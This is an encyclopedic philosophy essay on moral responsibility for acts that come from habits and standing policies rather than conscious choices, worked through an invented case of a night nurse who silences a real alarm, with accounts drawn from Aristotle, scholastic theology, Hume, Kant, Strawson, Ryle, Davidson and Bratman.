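# Moral responsibility for acts that come from a standing policy and not from a conscious choice

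## What it means to be responsible for a policy and not for a choice

Moral responsibility is the relation between a person and something she has done, or failed to do, that makes praise or blame for it fitting. It requires more than causing an outcome, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* entry points out, a young child can do without meeting the general requirements for responsibility. Philosophers have mostly studied responsibility for chosen acts, where someone thinks about what to do and then does it. But people often act from habit, or from resolutions they made years ago. Companies follow practices that none of their present staff adopted, and trained software acts from dispositions that no programmer wrote down. A *standing policy* is any such lasting, general source of action. The question is whether, and under what conditions, responsibility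 can attach to it. There is little literature on this question. In *Habit, Omission and Responsibility*, Douskos (2020) found it hard to find any systematic treatment of habitual acts in current accounts of moral responsibility.

### The alarm case

In an invented case, a nurse works nights on a ward where every bed has a monitor, and an alarm sounds at her desk when a patient's readings leave a set range. Of every 400 alarms, 399 are false, usually because a sensor has slipped or the patient has rolled over. In her first months she got up and looked each time. Then she began to silence an occasional alarm from the desk, once because she had just come from the bedside, once because the man in the next bed had finally fallen asleep, and once because she was on the phone to a doctor. After some years she does this without thinking. One night an alarm is real. She silences it while writing up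 a chart, and a minute later she could not say whether anything had sounded. The patient comes to harm, though she never decided to ignore him.

She might be blamed for any of four things. The most obvious is the single act of pressing the button that night (or, described as an omission, not going to the bed), though to her that press was no different from thousands of harmless ones. The second is the habit itself. The third is the earlier choices that formed the habit, which she made knowingly, though each was small and some were perfectly sensible. The fourth is that in all those years she never reviewed the habit to ask whether it was safe.

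The last candidate, her failure to review the policy, probably involved no decision either. *Vigilance and Control*, a paper on lapses of this kind, says of vices in general that very few people set out to become procrastinators or sloths, and that many such traits form and persist through omissions the person does not notice. If the lack of a decision excuses her pressing the button, it may also excuse her failure to review the policy, which would leave only the early choices as things she consciously did.

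Philosophers call responsibility for a thing *direct* when the person meets all the conditions for responsibility at the time of that thing. They call it *derivative* when she fails one of the conditions at that time but met it at some suitable earlier time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* and most of the literature use *tracing* to mean following responsibility back to that earlier time. The same entry allows that a person may be responsible for an act, an omission, a mental state, a character trait or an event, so the ordinary concept does not from the start rule out responsibility for a habit.

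### Control and awareness

Most theorists place two conditions on moral responsibility. The control condition requires that a person had the right sort of control over what she did. *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives force and coercion as examples of why this condition might not be met. The awareness condition, which specialists call the epistemic condition, requires that she knew enough about what she was doing.

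Nobody forced the nurse to touch the button, and no irresistible urge drove her to. She would have stopped herself if she had noticed what she was doing. But she did not notice, and it is hard to see what control she exercised at that instant over whether the patient got help. She seems to have had much more control over a longer period. On any quiet afternoon in those years, she could have resolved to look at the patient before touching the button and, with some effort, kept to it. Owens (2017), in *Habitual agency*, locates the freedom of habitual action in this longer-term control. On his view, a person who acts from habit is free because she can determine whether she acts from the habit at all, by judging whether it is a good habit to have, even though she does not determine what to do by judging the particular act.

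Awareness divides in a similar way. Fernando Rudy-Hiller's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) lists four things a person may need to be aware of: what she is doing, its moral significance, its consequences, and her alternatives. In his example, John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems blameless unless he is to blame for the mistake. The nurse is in one respect worse placed than John, because he had a false belief about his button while she had no thought about hers at all. When she pressed it, she lacked all four kinds of awareness.

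Whether the nurse had the relevant belief depends on how a person must hold it, and theorists disagree about that. An *occurrent* belief is one that a person is consciously thinking, and the stricter view requires this kind. A *dispositional* belief is one that she holds without having it in mind, as most people believe that Paris is in France. Those who accept dispositional belief cite cases like a babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and serves the wrong food. She seems blameworthy although she wasn't thinking of the allergy. The nurse had a dispositional belief too, since she knew that about one alarm in 400 is real and would have told any trainee so. But the babysitter had once learned the fact that mattered about this child, whereas the nurse never knew that this alarm was the real one. She knew about the alarms as a whole, and that is knowledge about her habit more than about her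 act.

So both conditions fit the habit better than they fit the button press. A defender of the nurse can reply that the press is what harmed the patient and what his family wants an answer for.

Douskos argues that unwitting omissions raise the same difficulty. In *Moral Responsibility for Unwitting Omissions*, Nelkin and Rickless describe people who leave a dog in a hot car or forget to pick up something they promised to fetch. People commonly hold them responsible, although they appear to lack both awareness and control. This could be a reason to loosen the conditions for responsibility or to distrust the common opinion, and the cases alone do not settle which.

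The nurse's own testimony may not help much either. Carruthers (2025) argues in *Illusions of Intentionality* that people readily explain habitual actions, including their own, by beliefs and desires, and that these explanations are often illusory. Suppose the nurse says afterwards that she thought the alarm was false. If he is right, her explanation is weak evidence that she made any judgement that night, including a mistaken one that could be criticised.

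Following Gary Watson, philosophers distinguish an *excuse*, which clears a generally responsible person of a particular charge, from an *exemption*, which puts someone, such as a small child, beyond blame altogether. The nurse is a competent adult, so only an excuse could clear her. It remains open whether an excuse for the press also covers the habit.

### Attributability, answerability and accountability

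People who disagree about the nurse may also mean different things by "responsible". Watson (1996) separated two senses, and Shoemaker (2011) argued for three in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*.

*Attributability* means that an act shows something about the agent's own values or character. The press is attributable to the nurse if it shows how little she cares about the rare patient in real trouble, and not merely that 399 false alarms have made her less alert to the sound.

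*Answerability* means that a person can properly be asked to justify an act or attitude. She is answerable for not looking, for example, if it makes sense to ask her "Why didn't you look?" and to expect a justification. It would make no sense to ask her to justify her heartbeat.

*Accountability* means that others may properly blame or sanction a person, or demand that she make amends. She is accountable if the patient's family may fairly resent her, or the hospital may fairly discipline her, for failing to give him the care she owed him.

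Shoemaker uses examples to argue that someone can be responsible in one of these senses but not in another. A mother may be unable to stop caring for a son who turns out to be a serial killer, though she judges him worthless. Her love reflects her character, so it is attributable to her, but Shoemaker thinks it rests on no reasons that she could be asked to defend, so she is not answerable for it. To separate answerability from accountability, he imagines a husband, George, who every year misses his wife's hints and buys her the carnations she dislikes. She is disappointed but takes it no further. In a second version, George has been having affairs, and she comes at him with a golf club. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Shoemaker's later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, attributability concerns a person's character, answerability her judgement and accountability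 her regard for others.

In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to a paper of the same title, Smith (2012) holds that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. She argues that George is answerable in both stories because his conduct in both reflects his evaluation of what matters, though the affairs are a more serious failure. She objects that attributability without answerability would make people responsible for too much. Obsessive-compulsive disorder, for example, explains much of what a sufferer does, yet most people do not hold the sufferer responsible for it.

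If Smith is right, whether the nurse is answerable depends on whether her failure to look reflects a judgement about reasons, for instance that an alarm from that desk is not worth getting up for. The judgement need not be conscious, and she need not remember her reasons, as long as she had them and one can reasonably expect her to defend them. This makes it much easier to hold her answerable, but it is still difficult to tell an unspoken judgement from a conditioned movement of the hand. If Shoemaker is right, one can say that the habit reflects badly on her and still doubt that anyone should punish her.

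### Kinds of standing policy

Owens calls an act *chosen* when the person does it as a result of thinking about what to do, and *deliberated* when that thinking includes what she ought to do. In his scheme, every deliberated act is chosen and every chosen act is intentional, but a person can act intentionally without choosing, as people do in most habitual action. Intentional acts that aren't chosen have different sources, and the differences matter for responsibility.

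A *personal policy* is a general intention to do a type of act in a type of situation. Owens's example is running every lunchtime. The runner adopts the whole pattern at once, for reasons that make it look good, such as her health.

A *habit* is a tendency to act in a certain way without fresh deliberation. A person acquires it by repeatedly choosing to act that way. Owens describes a man who walks on Monday because the sun is shining, on Tuesday to get away from his work and on Wednesday to escape a family row, and who by Friday has a habit of walking daily. No single reason explains the pattern, and he never approved it as a whole. The nurse acquired her habit this way too, so "Why did you adopt this practice?" has no straightforward answer in her case.

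An *automatic routine* is a repeated movement that the person never chose for a reason, such as probing a gap in one's teeth with the tongue. People often call this a habit too. *Explaining Actions With Habits* (2006) groups nail-biting with switching on the kettle in the morning, but Owens excludes nail-biting from the class that interests him because he never bit his nails intentionally in the first place. The nurse's movement that night felt to her much like the movement of a tongue, but it was a habit because she had originally chosen it for a reason.

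*Automatism* is complex behaviour in a state, such as sleepwalking, in which the person lacks ordinary awareness and control. For example, if a nurse walked to the desk in her sleep and pressed the same button, few people would blame her.

In machine learning, a *learned policy* is the trained mapping from situations to probabilities of actions. It is written π(a|s), the probability of action *a* in situation *s*. Suppose a program trained on old records receives a trace typical of a slipped sensor, and it silences the alarm with probability 0.98 and pages a nurse with probability 0.02. Then π(silence | such a trace) = 0.98. Calling this mapping a "policy" does not imply that the program ever intended anything or chose the pattern.

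Character traits and the practices of organisations are also standing policies. Owens mentions the worry that a university department will get into the habit of appointing its own graduates. Its members would still choose each appointment, but they would no longer consider the merits of outsiders.

Some definitions of habit would settle the moral question in advance. *Habits in action* (Pollard, 2002) defines habitual action as behaviour that is repeated, automatic and *responsible*, since it is under the agent's control. That may be true of most habits, but whether the nurse is responsible is in dispute, so the definition used here leaves responsibility out. How habits and policies explain action is a separate question, with its own literature since 1949.

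### Three claims about the nurse's habit

People who say the nurse is "responsible because of her habit" may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often does not support another.

*The policy is only evidence about the agent.* On this view, any responsibility belongs to the act or to the attitudes behind it, and the habit helps an observer work out what pressing the button expressed. Years of silencing alarms may suggest that she cares too little about her patients, or that she bore this patient no disregard and would have done the same with anyone in the bed.

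*The nurse is responsible for the policy itself.* On this reading, she can be blamed for the habit even in a year when no real alarm sounds. Smith's discussion of racism counts against this reading. She argues that to call someone a racist is to say that the person's particular attitudes warrant a certain criticism. Once we have held the person responsible for their contempt and their refusal to hire, it makes little sense to ask whether they are also responsible for their racism. The argument is persuasive for racism, which on Smith's account consists of such attitudes. It applies less easily to the nurse, whose habit may consist largely of where her hand and her attention go, and who could have changed it without first changing her mind about anything.

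*The policy makes her responsible for each act that comes from it.* This is the most ambitious of the three claims, because it would make her responsible for a press of the button that she did not notice. It goes beyond the claim that she is responsible for the habit, since someone can accept that and still deny that it settles anything about the particular night. The claim about each act is also incompatible with the claim that the habit is only evidence.

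A principle that Carolina Sartorio proposed in 2016, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows what the ambitious claim needs. If an agent is responsible for X, X causes Y, and the relevant epistemic conditions obtain, then she is responsible for Y too. Let X be the habit and Y the silencing of the real alarm. It is easy to grant that the habit caused the silencing, but theorists disagree about how specific the agent's foresight must be. Some require a belief that an event of exactly the kind that occurred could result. Others, as Rudy-Hiller's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains, accept a more general belief that someone might come to harm. The nurse had no way of knowing which alarm was real, but she knew that one in 400 was, so she could have formed the general belief whenever she cared to think about it.

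## Responsibility for settled character from Aristotle to Kant

A person's character is the broadest standing policy they have, so arguments about whether people are responsible for their characters also apply, with some adjustment, to a habit like the nurse's. One of the earliest of these arguments is in Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, written around 335 BC.

### Aristotle on becoming careless

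In Book III, Aristotle calls an act voluntary when its origin lies in the person and she knows the particular circumstances. Choice is narrower because it also requires prior deliberation. He says that children, animals and people acting on the spur of the moment all act voluntarily without choosing. *The Rationality of Habitual Actions* attributes to him the view that an act can have moral status without conscious thought. He even thinks unprepared acts reveal more about character. A man who stays calm in a sudden alarm is braver, in his view, than one who stays calm in a danger he foresaw, because the first man had no time to prepare and must have acted from his state of character.

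So the nurse cannot excuse herself merely by saying that she did not choose. Her ignorance is a better excuse. Aristotle holds that someone who does not know the circumstances of her act, and is pained by it afterwards, acts involuntarily and may deserve pardon or pity. The nurse did not know that this alarm was real, and she is presumably horrified. But in chapter 5 Aristotle limits this excuse in five steps.

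1. Lawmakers punish people even for ignorance, if they are responsible for being ignorant. They double the penalty for a drunk offender, since he could have stayed sober and his drinking caused his ignorance.
2. They also punish ignorance that comes from carelessness, because they assume that the careless person had the power to take care.
3. Someone may object that he is perhaps just the kind of man who does not take care.
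4. Aristotle replies that such people made themselves careless by living slackly, as others make themselves unjust by cheating or self-indulgent by drinking. Repeated acts produce the matching character, as anyone can see from athletes in training.
5. Only a thoroughly senseless person could fail to know this. So a man who knowingly does the things that will make him unjust becomes unjust voluntarily.

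Aristotle holds the man responsible for his settled character even if he can no longer change it. He compares him to someone who fell ill by ignoring his doctors and cannot now recover by wishing to, and to someone who cannot call back a stone he has thrown, though it was once in his power not to throw it.

Aristotle also considers the deeper objection that nobody may control what he aims at, because everyone pursues what appears good to him and how things appear depends on his character. He answers that if a person is somehow responsible for his character, he is also somehow responsible for how things appear to him. If he is not, nobody is responsible for doing wrong, but then virtue is no more voluntary than vice. This is a good answer to an opponent who wants to keep praise and drop only blame, but an opponent willing to drop both can accept that neither virtue nor vice is voluntary.

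At the end of the chapter, Aristotle concedes that people who know the facts control their actions from beginning to end, but control only the beginning of a state of character. After that it grows by stages that are no easier to notice than those of an illness. This is hard to reconcile with step 5, because the nurse may know that repetition forms habits and still not notice one forming in herself. Aristotle's cheat knows each time that he is cheating, but the nurse was not being careless when she silenced an alarm because she had just come from the bedside. Aristotle's argument applies to her only from the time she began silencing alarms without any such reason, and by then the habit may already have been half formed. Modern tracing theories face the same difficulty because they also look for an earlier choice.

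### The scholastic grades of intention

Aristotle looks for the nurse's responsibility in her past. Catholic theologians in the scholastic tradition asked whether a past act of will can still influence a present act. The question had practical importance because a priest's mind may wander while he baptises a child, and the parents need to know whether the baptism counts. The Catholic Encyclopedia's *Intention* (1910) distinguishes four grades. In all four versions of the following example, a priest pours water over a child's head.

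*Actual intention.* As he pours, he has it in mind that he is baptising the child.

A priest has a *virtual intention* when he goes to the font to baptise a child but thinks about his lunch while he pours. His attention has lapsed, but his earlier decision still guides what he does, so his will is still at work.

An intention is *habitual* if a person has never taken it back but it plays no part in what he is doing. For example, a man decides to baptise a child, and the following week he pours the water while sleepwalking.

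A man is only cooling a child's fever and has never thought of baptising the child. He has an *interpretative intention* to baptise it if he would have meant to do so had he known that it was dying unbaptised.

According to the Catholic Encyclopedia, a virtual intention is enough for a priest administering a sacrament, since an actual one would often be impossible. A habitual or interpretative intention is not enough, because it cannot influence what he does at the time. A habitual intention is enough for the person receiving a sacrament, except that penance and marriage ordinarily seem to require a virtual one. For an unconscious person in danger of death, it can be enough that he once had a general wish to receive such help and never withdrew it. An indulgence probably requires a habitual intention at most, and paying a debt requires no intention at all, provided the creditor receives the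 money.

Writers did not always use the names consistently. A text quoted in *Folia Canonica 11* (2008) calls the distracted priest's intention "habitual" and accepts it as sufficient, though on the later scheme it would be virtual. EWTN's *On the Intention Required in the Minister of the Sacraments* follows the later scheme, and adds that an act done with a merely habitual intention "cannot be called a human act", which in scholastic usage means an act that comes from a person's reason and will.

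Most of these rulings concern whether a rite is valid, not whether anyone is guilty. But the distinction between virtual and habitual intention is useful for the nurse's case, because it depends on whether an earlier decision is still helping to produce the act. Her habit plainly helped to produce the press, but she seems not to have made an earlier decision that the press was carrying out, since she only ever decided about alarms one at a time. By contrast, Owens's runner, who once resolved to run every lunchtime, has a virtual intention on any day when he sets off thinking of something else.

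The scheme also rules out the argument against the nurse that she would have silenced the alarm even if she had thought about it. If true, this gives her only an interpretative intention, which may reveal something about her character but does not mean that she willed the press.

### Hume on acts as signs of character

Aristotle traces people's responsibility for their characters to their acts. In the eighteenth century, David Hume reversed this order and traced responsibility for acts to character. *Hume on Exculpation* (2009) quotes his remark that actions are "temporary and perishing". On his view, if an act comes from nothing lasting in the person, nothing in her remains to blame once it is over, so she is not responsible for it even if it was bad. *Hume on Characters, Virtues, and 'Durable Principles of the Mind'* quotes his stronger claim that an action is virtuous or vicious "only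 as a sign of some quality or character".

Hume bases his account of blame on his theory of the passions. To blame someone is to have a feeling about her, and that feeling must be directed at something in her. In a passage quoted in *Hume on Responsibility*, he says that merely causing an act connects a person to it too weakly for blame. An intention makes a stronger connection because it shows qualities in her that remain after the act, and these lead the observer's thoughts from the act to the person.

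Hume's account does not require the person to have chosen her character, so he does not need Aristotle's appeal to a history of slack living. This makes his account simpler but leaves it open to an objection. Desires implanted by indoctrination or brainwashing can last as long as any others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, against the compatibilist tradition to which Hume belongs, that people with such desires may act as they choose, and we still doubt that they are responsible.

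Acts out of character are a harder test for Hume. Suppose a colleague of the nurse has gone to the bedside at every alarm for twenty years. One night a patient insults her, and when his alarm sounds she switches it off out of spite, knowing that he may need help. She never does anything like it again. If the act came from nothing durable in her, Hume has to say that she is not responsible for it. That is very hard to believe, because she knew what she was doing and meant to do it. Hume's view also leaves the first nurse open to blame because her habit is durable, even though she meant no harm to anyone.

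Hume could answer that the spite did reveal something lasting, perhaps a readiness to be cruel when humiliated, which twenty quiet years had never brought out. His remark about intentions supports this answer. But if a single spiteful intention proves a lasting trait, so does almost any intention, and the requirement excludes little besides accidents. He also says that the durable principles he has in mind "extend over the whole conduct", and the colleague's spite did not. Interpreters have asked whether he thought that people are not responsible for acts out of character or that such acts never really occur. Neither view seems right about the colleague, so durability is probably not necessary for blame. It may still be true that we blame acts for what they express, even if it is brief. Hume's modern heirs, the attributionists, work with this looser idea.

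The durability of the first nurse's habit does not settle her case either, because Hume requires a connection to what he calls the "sensible and thinking part" of the person. Her habit has that connection if it consists in indifference to her patients, but not if it is only a trained movement of the hand, even one that has lasted for years.

### Kant on the basic disposition

Immanuel Kant thought that people are responsible for their character only if they chose it freely. In *Religion within the Limits of Reason Alone* (1793), he holds that each person has a single basic disposition (in German, *Gesinnung*). This disposition is her most general maxim, or principle of action, and all her more specific maxims rest on it. It determines whether she puts morality before self-interest or the reverse. Kant claims that she adopted this disposition freely, but not at any moment in time.

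Three of Kant's other commitments led him to conclude that a person freely adopts her basic disposition outside time, as she is in herself and not as she appears in experience. He held that she must have made herself good or evil by her own free choice, because otherwise nobody could hold her responsible for being so. He also held that every event in time follows necessarily from earlier events. If a girl chose her character at seven, the choice would follow from what had happened when she was six, and so on back to before her birth. Finally, he held that the disposition underlies every choice she makes in her life, so it cannot be one of those choices. Kant did not claim to know how the adoption happens. He thought we could not explain why someone adopted her basic maxim, since the explanation would have to cite another maxim, which she would also have had to adopt.

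Kant holds that when we look for the rational origin of an evil act, we must regard the person as if she had fallen into it directly from innocence. A long-standing habit is therefore no excuse. Aristotle thinks the unjust man can no longer stop being unjust, but Kant treats each wrong act as a fresh use of freedom, however often the person has done the same thing before.

Critics object that a choice outside time leaves no room for moral education or the slow cultivation of better feelings. Kant's defenders reply that a person adopts her disposition outside time, while her conduct and feelings improve gradually in experience. Kant mentions a liar who becomes truthful for the sake of his reputation, and so acquires a better habit without changing his disposition. Kant would say something similar about the nurse if she began looking at her patients only because the hospital had started to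 audit the alarms. This distinction makes his view consistent, but it gives the hospital and the patient's family little basis for judging her disposition, because they can observe only how she behaves.

### The regress and Strawson's argument

If a person is responsible for her character only because she chose it, we have to ask what she was like when she chose it. Aristotle's careless man became careless by living slackly, but presumably he lived slackly because of what he was already like. Aristotle says in Book II that the habits people form in early youth make all the difference, but people don't choose how they are brought up.

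Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, turned this worry into what he calls the Basic Argument. In slightly shortened form it runs:

1. The acts that matter most to a theory of free action are those that people do for a reason, as opposed to reflexes and "mindlessly habitual actions".
2. What a person does for a reason depends on how she is mentally.
3. So to be truly responsible for what she does, she must be truly responsible for how she is mentally, at least in some respects.
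4. To be truly responsible for that, she must have consciously chosen to be that way, and have succeeded in becoming so.
5. She could make such a choice only if she already had some principles of choice, P1, such as preferences, values or ideals.
6. So she must also be truly responsible for having P1.
7. For that, she must have chosen P1 in the same conscious and reasoned way.
8. But then she must already have had other principles, P2, by which she chose P1.
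9. The same holds of P2, and so on. She would have to complete an infinite series of choices.
10. Since nobody can do that, nobody is ever truly responsible for anything.

Strawson uses "true" responsibility to mean the kind that would make it at least intelligible that someone could justly suffer in hell for ever or be rewarded in heaven. He argues that whether determinism is true makes no difference, because any part chance played in forming a person's character was good or bad luck, which does not make her responsible.

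Step 1 sets aside acts like the nurse's. In a later restatement, *The Bounds of Freedom*, Strawson explains that people do hold each other responsible for habitual acts, but that such acts raise "no fundamentally different questions". But the nurse differs in one way from a person who deliberately trained herself to be brave. That person meets the demand in step 4 once, and Strawson needs the later steps to show that once is not enough. The nurse never meets it, because she never consciously chose to have the habit. Anyone who accepts steps 3 and 4 can therefore conclude that she is not responsible without appealing to a regress.

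Kant places the choice of character outside time, but this does not obviously solve the problem. It removes the question of when the person chose, but Strawson asks what principles she chose by, and that question applies to a timeless choice too. Strawson suspects that Kant wanted ultimate self-determination to take place "in some unintelligibly non-temporal manner".

Hume's theory suggests that we can avoid the regress by denying step 3, so that a person can be responsible for what she does without having made herself from nothing. Hartman defends a version of this reply in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*. Strawson's main support for step 3 is that it is implicit in ordinary thought, and Hartman argues that the opposite is implicit there too. He imagines two citizens who pass a beggar. The one with a good upbringing stops to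 help, and the other walks on, though he would have helped if he had been raised equally well. Most of us give the helper more credit, even though neither man chose his upbringing. But we are also inclined to say that praise and blame should depend only on what a person can control, and by that standard the two men seem to deserve the same. Hartman concludes that common sense is divided, so Strawson cannot use it to support step 3. He adds that some kinds of luck in a person's make-up destroy responsibility, but others are harmless or even help her to become a responsible agent.

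Other critics give different reasons for rejecting step 3. Some say it is more plausible that people can be responsible than that step 3 is true. Others believe that agents can cause their own acts directly, and that this gives them enough control to be responsible, whatever the origin of their characters. The second view depends on a substantial metaphysical claim that Hartman's argument does not need.

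Strawson can reply that none of this gives us ultimate responsibility, and he is probably right. But in *The Bounds of Freedom* he also grants that, in an important sense, people can be fully responsible for their actions even though they did not make themselves. Eternal punishment might well require ultimate responsibility, but it is much less clear that a disciplinary hearing or the resentment of the patient's family does. For those, it may be enough that we are, as Aristotle says, "somehow partly responsible" for our states of character. The nurse's responsibility for her habit would then be a matter of degree, depending on how early she could have noticed what she was doing and how hard it would have been to stop.

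## Policies and habits in the theory of action since 1949

Strawson set "mindlessly habitual" acts aside because he thought they raised no new questions about responsibility, but philosophers of action have found them harder to set aside. The nurse can be blamed for pressing the button only if the press was something she did, and not something that merely happened in her body, like a heartbeat. Philosophers disagree about what makes the difference, and on some theories it is doubtful whether a habitual movement counts as something the person did.

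### Ryle on acts of will

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle attacked a picture of the mind that he traced to Descartes. On that picture, a movement is voluntary because an inner act of will, or volition, comes just before it and causes it, and intelligent because the person first went over the right rules in her head.

Ryle objected that nobody seems ever to have come across a volition. People can say what they did before lunch and which parts of it were difficult, but not how many acts of will they performed. He also argued that if volitions make movements voluntary, we can ask whether the volitions are voluntary too. If they are, each needs an earlier volition, and so on without end. If they are not, something the person could not help set off the movement, and it is hard to see how that could make the movement voluntary. A similar regress faces the view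 that acting intelligently requires first going over the rules, because someone can go over the rules cleverly or stupidly.

Strawson's Basic Argument has a similar structure, but he accepts the demand that starts the regress and concludes that nobody can meet it, whereas Ryle rejects the demand.

Ryle explained actions by dispositions instead of inner acts. A window breaks because a stone hits it and also because glass is brittle, but the brittleness is not a second, hidden event. Ryle thinks that when we say a man boasted out of vanity, we mean that he is the kind of man who boasts when he sees a chance of being admired, not that he felt a pang of vanity before he boasted. If Ryle is right, a standing policy can explain an act even when nothing relevant crossed the person's mind at the time.

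Ryle distinguished two kinds of acquired disposition, habits and skills, as Felletti (2023) explains in *Habitual Actions and Intentionality*. People acquire a habit by drill and then act on it without minding what they are doing, as adults do when they recall their multiplication tables. Using a skill takes care each time. A mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark attends to every step, though he may not be thinking about rules. Owens quotes Ryle's remark that an action done from pure habit is "not done on purpose".

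The regress is a good argument against acts of will, but it does not show that beliefs and desires play no part in causing what people do. People do not perform desires, so there is no need to ask whether they perform them voluntarily.

### The causal theory and the trouble with habits

The American philosopher Donald Davidson developed this alternative in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). On his account, a person who acts for a reason wants something and believes that the act will help to bring it about, and the desire and belief together cause the act. His main argument concerns people who have more than one reason for an act. Suppose that in her first year the nurse presses a button at the desk to silence an alarm. She wants the man in the next bed to sleep, and she also wants to finish her tea in peace. Either desire gives her a reason to press the button, but she may have pressed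 it only for the man's sake. Davidson argues that, if so, the best explanation is that the first desire caused her to press it and the second did not. Ryle's dispositions do not obviously explain the difference, since she may be disposed both to be kind and to enjoy her tea.

However, Davidson showed that a desire and belief can cause an act without making it intentional. In his example, which *An Anscombean Perspective on Habitual Action* (Kalis and Ometto, 2019) discusses at length, a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement that they would have justified, yet he did not drop the man intentionally. For an act to be intentional, the desire and belief have to cause it in the right way, and philosophers still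 disagree about what the right way is. Many later versions of the theory add a step, in which the desire and belief cause an intention and the intention causes the act.

Lumer (2017), in *Automatic Actions*, explains why this theory matters for responsibility. In his view, an intention brings together a person's various desires and concerns, so an act it causes expresses her personality and puts her conscious self in control. He thinks moral, civil and criminal responsibility, as people usually understand them, depend on this.

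Habitual acts do not seem to fit the theory. Felletti uses three kinds of evidence to argue that intentions do not cause them. The first is the experience of acting from habit. People type a password while wondering what to do on New Year's Eve, without being aware of any intention to type it. The second is that habits misfire. Lumer mentions a bus driver who, in his own car on his usual route, swings out to stop at a bus stop. The third is that a habit can work against what a person wants at the time. Kalis and Ometto describe a runner who may reach for her shoes at nine o'clock although she seriously injured her knee the day before. They also retell a story about Soviet soldiers on a secret mission to Cuba who stepped ashore and marched away in perfect formation.

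The misfires show that a habit can produce an act without any present desire to support it, but not that this happens on ordinary days, when the runner is healthy and wants to run. Causal theorists can say that on those days she acts from an intention she is not conscious of. Kalis and Ometto say that Nomy Arpaly and Peter Railton both defend views of this kind, on which acting for a reason does not require conscious deliberation.

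Kalis and Ometto make two objections to such views. They ask what entitles anyone to assume that an unconscious intention is present in exactly the cases where the theory needs one. They also argue that the proposal makes the climber's case harder to exclude. Causal theorists usually explain "the right way" by saying that the person reasons her way to the act or endorses her desire as a reason for it, but both seem to be missing when she acts from habit.

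The second objection is less damaging than it looks, because there is another way to exclude the climber. His grip would have loosened whether or not the rope was still holding anyone, since fear was weakening his fingers and nothing was guiding them. The runner's desire, however, guides her movements. If someone has moved her shoes to another cupboard, she looks for them there, and when she remembers her knee she stops. A causal theorist can say that a desire causes an act in the right way when it keeps guiding the movement like this, which does not require conscious thought. But the more the theory relies on guidance, the less it needs an intention that comes before the act. Felletti draws a similar conclusion when she calls habitual acts "non-intentional controlled actions", which allows the causal theory to stand as a theory of intentional action only.

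Lumer defends the causal theory by arguing that an earlier intention can cause an automatic act. In one of his examples, a mafioso has put a bomb under a road and can see only a narrow strip of the road. An accomplice tells him that his enemy is approaching, and he presses the trigger as fast as he can when the next car appears. He may form no new intention when he sees the car, but he formed one a minute earlier, and it caused him to press. Lumer examines several mechanisms that produce automatic behaviour and finds that the behaviour is intentional in all but one, the habit that a person acquires naturally, without intending to acquire it. The nurse's habit seems to be of this kind. Lumer still thinks that people can be responsible for what they do from such habits, but the causal theory alone does not explain why.

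### Bratman on personal policies

Personal policies are general, unlike the mafioso's intention, which was for one occasion. Michael Bratman developed the best-known account of them in his planning theory of intention, which he set out in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). He thinks that intentions are states of mind in their own right and not just combinations of beliefs and desires. In *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000), he lists three core features of human agency: people reflect on their motives, make plans and policies, and think of themselves as agents who last over time.

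A policy settles a question in advance. Once Owens's runner has decided to run every lunchtime, she no longer asks whether to run on Tuesday, but she has to work out where to shower and what to say to a colleague who suggests lunch. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, likewise describes plans as settling practical questions, raising further questions about means, and ruling out answers that do not fit.

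A policy also resists reconsideration. Thinking takes time, and people think badly when they are tired or hungry. The runner can decide more sensibly in the evening than at noon, when lunch is tempting. The philosopher Richard Holton, in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), studies resolutions, which are intentions a person forms partly to hold out against desires she expects to have later. Owens draws a surprising consequence from Bratman's and Holton's work. Suppose it is drizzling and the runner has not missed a day for months. If she reconsidered, she might rationally decide to stay indoors, because one run makes little difference. But it may still be rational for her not to reconsider, and so to run. She can keep to her policy by remembering that she has decided. If she went through the advantages of being resolute, she would be deliberating again and would lose those advantages.

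Policies allow exceptions too. In Owens's version of the example, the runner's policy stops her from considering discomfort but not danger. She should not ask herself whether a summer shower is a reason to stay in, although she may wish it would stop. She may ask herself whether a tropical storm is a reason to stay in. On Bratman's account, she can also keep the policy but decide not to apply it on a particular day.

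A person does not usually deliberate about when to deliberate. Bratman himself writes of "habits of non-reconsideration", and someone could pick up such a habit as gradually as the nurse picked up hers. So even when someone adopted a policy for good reasons, habit determines when she stops to think.

### Policies that speak for the agent

People sometimes act on desires that they would rather not have. In 1971 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed that a desire is truly a person's own when she also has a second-order desire for it to move her to act. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is only one more desire. If a woman wants revenge and also wants not to act on that desire, she has two conflicting desires, and Frankfurt has not explained why the second should represent her better than the first.

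Bratman's answer is that the state which represents her is a policy. By a *self-governing policy* he means a policy about how much weight to give to various considerations when deciding what to do. The woman might have a policy of giving her wish for revenge no weight at all. A review of his book *Structures of Agency* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sets out his reasons for thinking that such a policy speaks for her. In outline, they are these:

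1. According to a tradition that goes back to John Locke, a person at forty is the same person as she was at twenty partly because of psychological ties between the two.
2. Memories and intentions create such ties by their nature. When she intends to do something next year, her intention refers forward to the same person who will then do it. Beliefs and ordinary desires may last just as long without referring to her past or future self.
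3. Policies are general, so they organise more of her life than an intention to do a single thing.
4. So when a policy about weights guides her thinking, the state in control is one that helps to make her the person she is over time. It therefore has a better claim than a passing desire to count as *her* being in control.

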